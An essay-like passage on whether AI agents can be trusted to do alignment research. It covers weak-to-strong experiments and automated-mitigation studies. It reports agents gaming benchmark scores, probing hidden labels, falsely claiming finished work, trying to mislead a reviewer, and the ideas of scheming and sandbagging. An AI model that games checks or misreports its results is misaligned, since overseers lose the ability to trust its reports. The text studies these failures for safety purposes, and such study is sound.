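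Against this, Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is normal science, and that biology and physics have made progress without relying on a single score. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Agents that do this empirical work well could also help people evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

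This reply works well for individual experiments but less well for judgments about the whole field. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that later experiments correct mistakes in physics, whereas an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

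Combining the evidence is difficult because studies by similar agents may share assumptions. Suppose ten papers all find that a new model is safe. Each was certain to reach that conclusion if the model is safe, and had a 50% chance of reaching it if the model is dangerous. If the papers are independent, they lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all ten favorable even for a dangerous model, the probability is about 9%, even though every paper reported its own results correctly.

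### The automated weak-to-strong experiment

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an alignment problem that a program can score. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the stronger model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered,

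PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where S is the strong model's result, W is the weak model's, and C is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and a method reaches 75%, its PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

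The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even the agents without directions reached almost three times the human score.

The best method also worked on new kinds of data, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of getting judgments out of the model was too simple. As with the ten detectors, a weak test may have made a good idea look bad.

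Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On math, one agent had the strong model choose the most common answer and ignore the weak model. On coding, agents ran the programs to find out which were correct. Agents also inferred the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They found and disqualified such entries, but because agents could submit without limit, even legitimate methods could overfit the test data. The math and coding results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 score.

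### What the score can and cannot reveal

A fixed score makes it easy to see when a method is doing badly. In development runs, agents also read their training logs to find out why. If a run failed because training became numerically unstable, an agent could change the settings and try again, whereas a search guided only by scores might abandon the whole direction. Wen and colleagues did not test this at full scale, but agents in other studies often missed this distinction between a failed run and a failed idea.

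An agent cannot tell from its score that the problem is a poor substitute for the real one. It could reach a PGR of 0.97 without learning whether its method would help people supervise a superhuman system. The disappointing result on Sonnet 4 came from a further test that humans chose to run. Because this problem turned out to be largely solvable as measured by PGR, no agent had to recognize that a goal was unreachable.

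Some failures may also have been specific to small models. Approaches that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the model through examples in its prompt, mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. An agent that recorded these approaches as dead ends might have been wrong, even if it reported the experiments accurately.

The human researchers did not reliably judge which directions were tractable either, since agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This approach depends on a quick and reliable way to recognize success, as does the parallel search for a proof described earlier.

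### The pull of measurable problems

People may give more scored problems to agents that do well on them, and agents that choose their own questions can drift toward easier ones, as those in Station did. But progress on measurable problems can still be real. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

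Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, or until their results leveled off. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, on larger models, and in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

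Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tackled. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

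These results weaken the claim that agents only improve the numbers they are given, but they do not show that agents can judge which problems are hard. Sycophancy had the lowest score, at 26%, and 98% of the methods tried on it used the same basic technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The low score is therefore mostly evidence about that technique, though an agent might take it to mean that sycophancy is the hardest of the ten. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged to be novel, the new method scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in the simulated conversations.

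Humans had also chosen the ten problems and validated the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. Such a failure might be new, or it might have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They also expect some harder failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make each experiment slower. A company could then mistake rapid progress on the failures it measures for progress on the whole field.

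### Rewards for good news

Training can teach agents to give good news even when it is false. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an agent trained on human approval learns to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so its remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers miss. They cite tests by the models' developers on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. An alignment research agent that behaved this way would report success on an unsolvable problem.

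Companies have a similar incentive, because they can sell a model once they judge it safe. Anthropic warned in 2023 that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems.

But agents and companies sometimes report bad news. The agents in the shadow evaluations replaced appealing claims with negative results, though one did so far too readily. OpenAI has trained models to follow their answers with "confessions", honest reports of their shortcomings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that fully automates its own improvement.

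Carlsmith adds that flattery and cheating also hold back capabilities research and other profitable work, so companies have strong economic incentives to fix them. Those incentives are probably strongest where a false report soon causes a visible failure. A false report that an alignment method works might cause no trouble until the company uses the method on a much stronger model. Confessions are also limited, because an agent can only confess a failure it has noticed.

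### An agent that misreports on purpose

A scheming agent, one that covertly pursues its own goals, could report that a broken safety method works. It could also hold back good work, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. To a developer, sandbagging would look just like a hard problem, so a report that alignment is harder than expected needs checking as much as a report of success does.

Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research might not be either. An agent can run interpretability experiments without a long-term goal of its own. Even if some agents did scheme, developers might detect it or give those agents only work that can be checked thoroughly. But this would help least with conceptual research, where checking is weakest.

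Bowkis and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on this premise. Even if every agent were trying to help, shared assumptions and errors that reviewers miss could hide a stall in research. Ruling out scheming would remove one reason to distrust an agent's report, but it would not show that the agent can judge how hard a field is.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes tried to deceive the software that checked their work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approves proposals. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. The 2.4% covers only the cheating Chen and colleagues caught, and they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

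### Who sets the research agenda

According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* (2026), OpenAI says that it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and that humans still oversee research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It hopes that by March 2028 it will have an automated researcher that can generate its own research questions.

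In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, who heads The Anthropic Institute, predicts that an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself completely autonomously by the end of 2028. He notes that the ideas for improving AI have always had to come from humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that AI capable of fully building its own successors could increase the risk that humans lose control.

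Human control of priorities is a safeguard, but it may weaken as agents do more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect people at a later stage to act like a funding body, reading results and deciding what to support next. Such a body depends on what the agents choose to report, and could become overconfident like the coding reviewers who saw only finished patches.

One partial remedy is to have agents commit in writing before they see any results. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before training began, and the software froze the text so the agent could not revise it afterward. A company could require the same for a whole research direction, including a forecast, so the people who set priorities could see when the agent missed the forecast.

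A report of difficulty can also be valuable. Carlsmith argues that even if neither people nor AI can find a way to build safe superintelligence, automated research could help produce evidence of this, which could motivate companies and governments to hold back. For that to happen, an agent must be able to submit "we have not solved this, and here is why" as a finished result.
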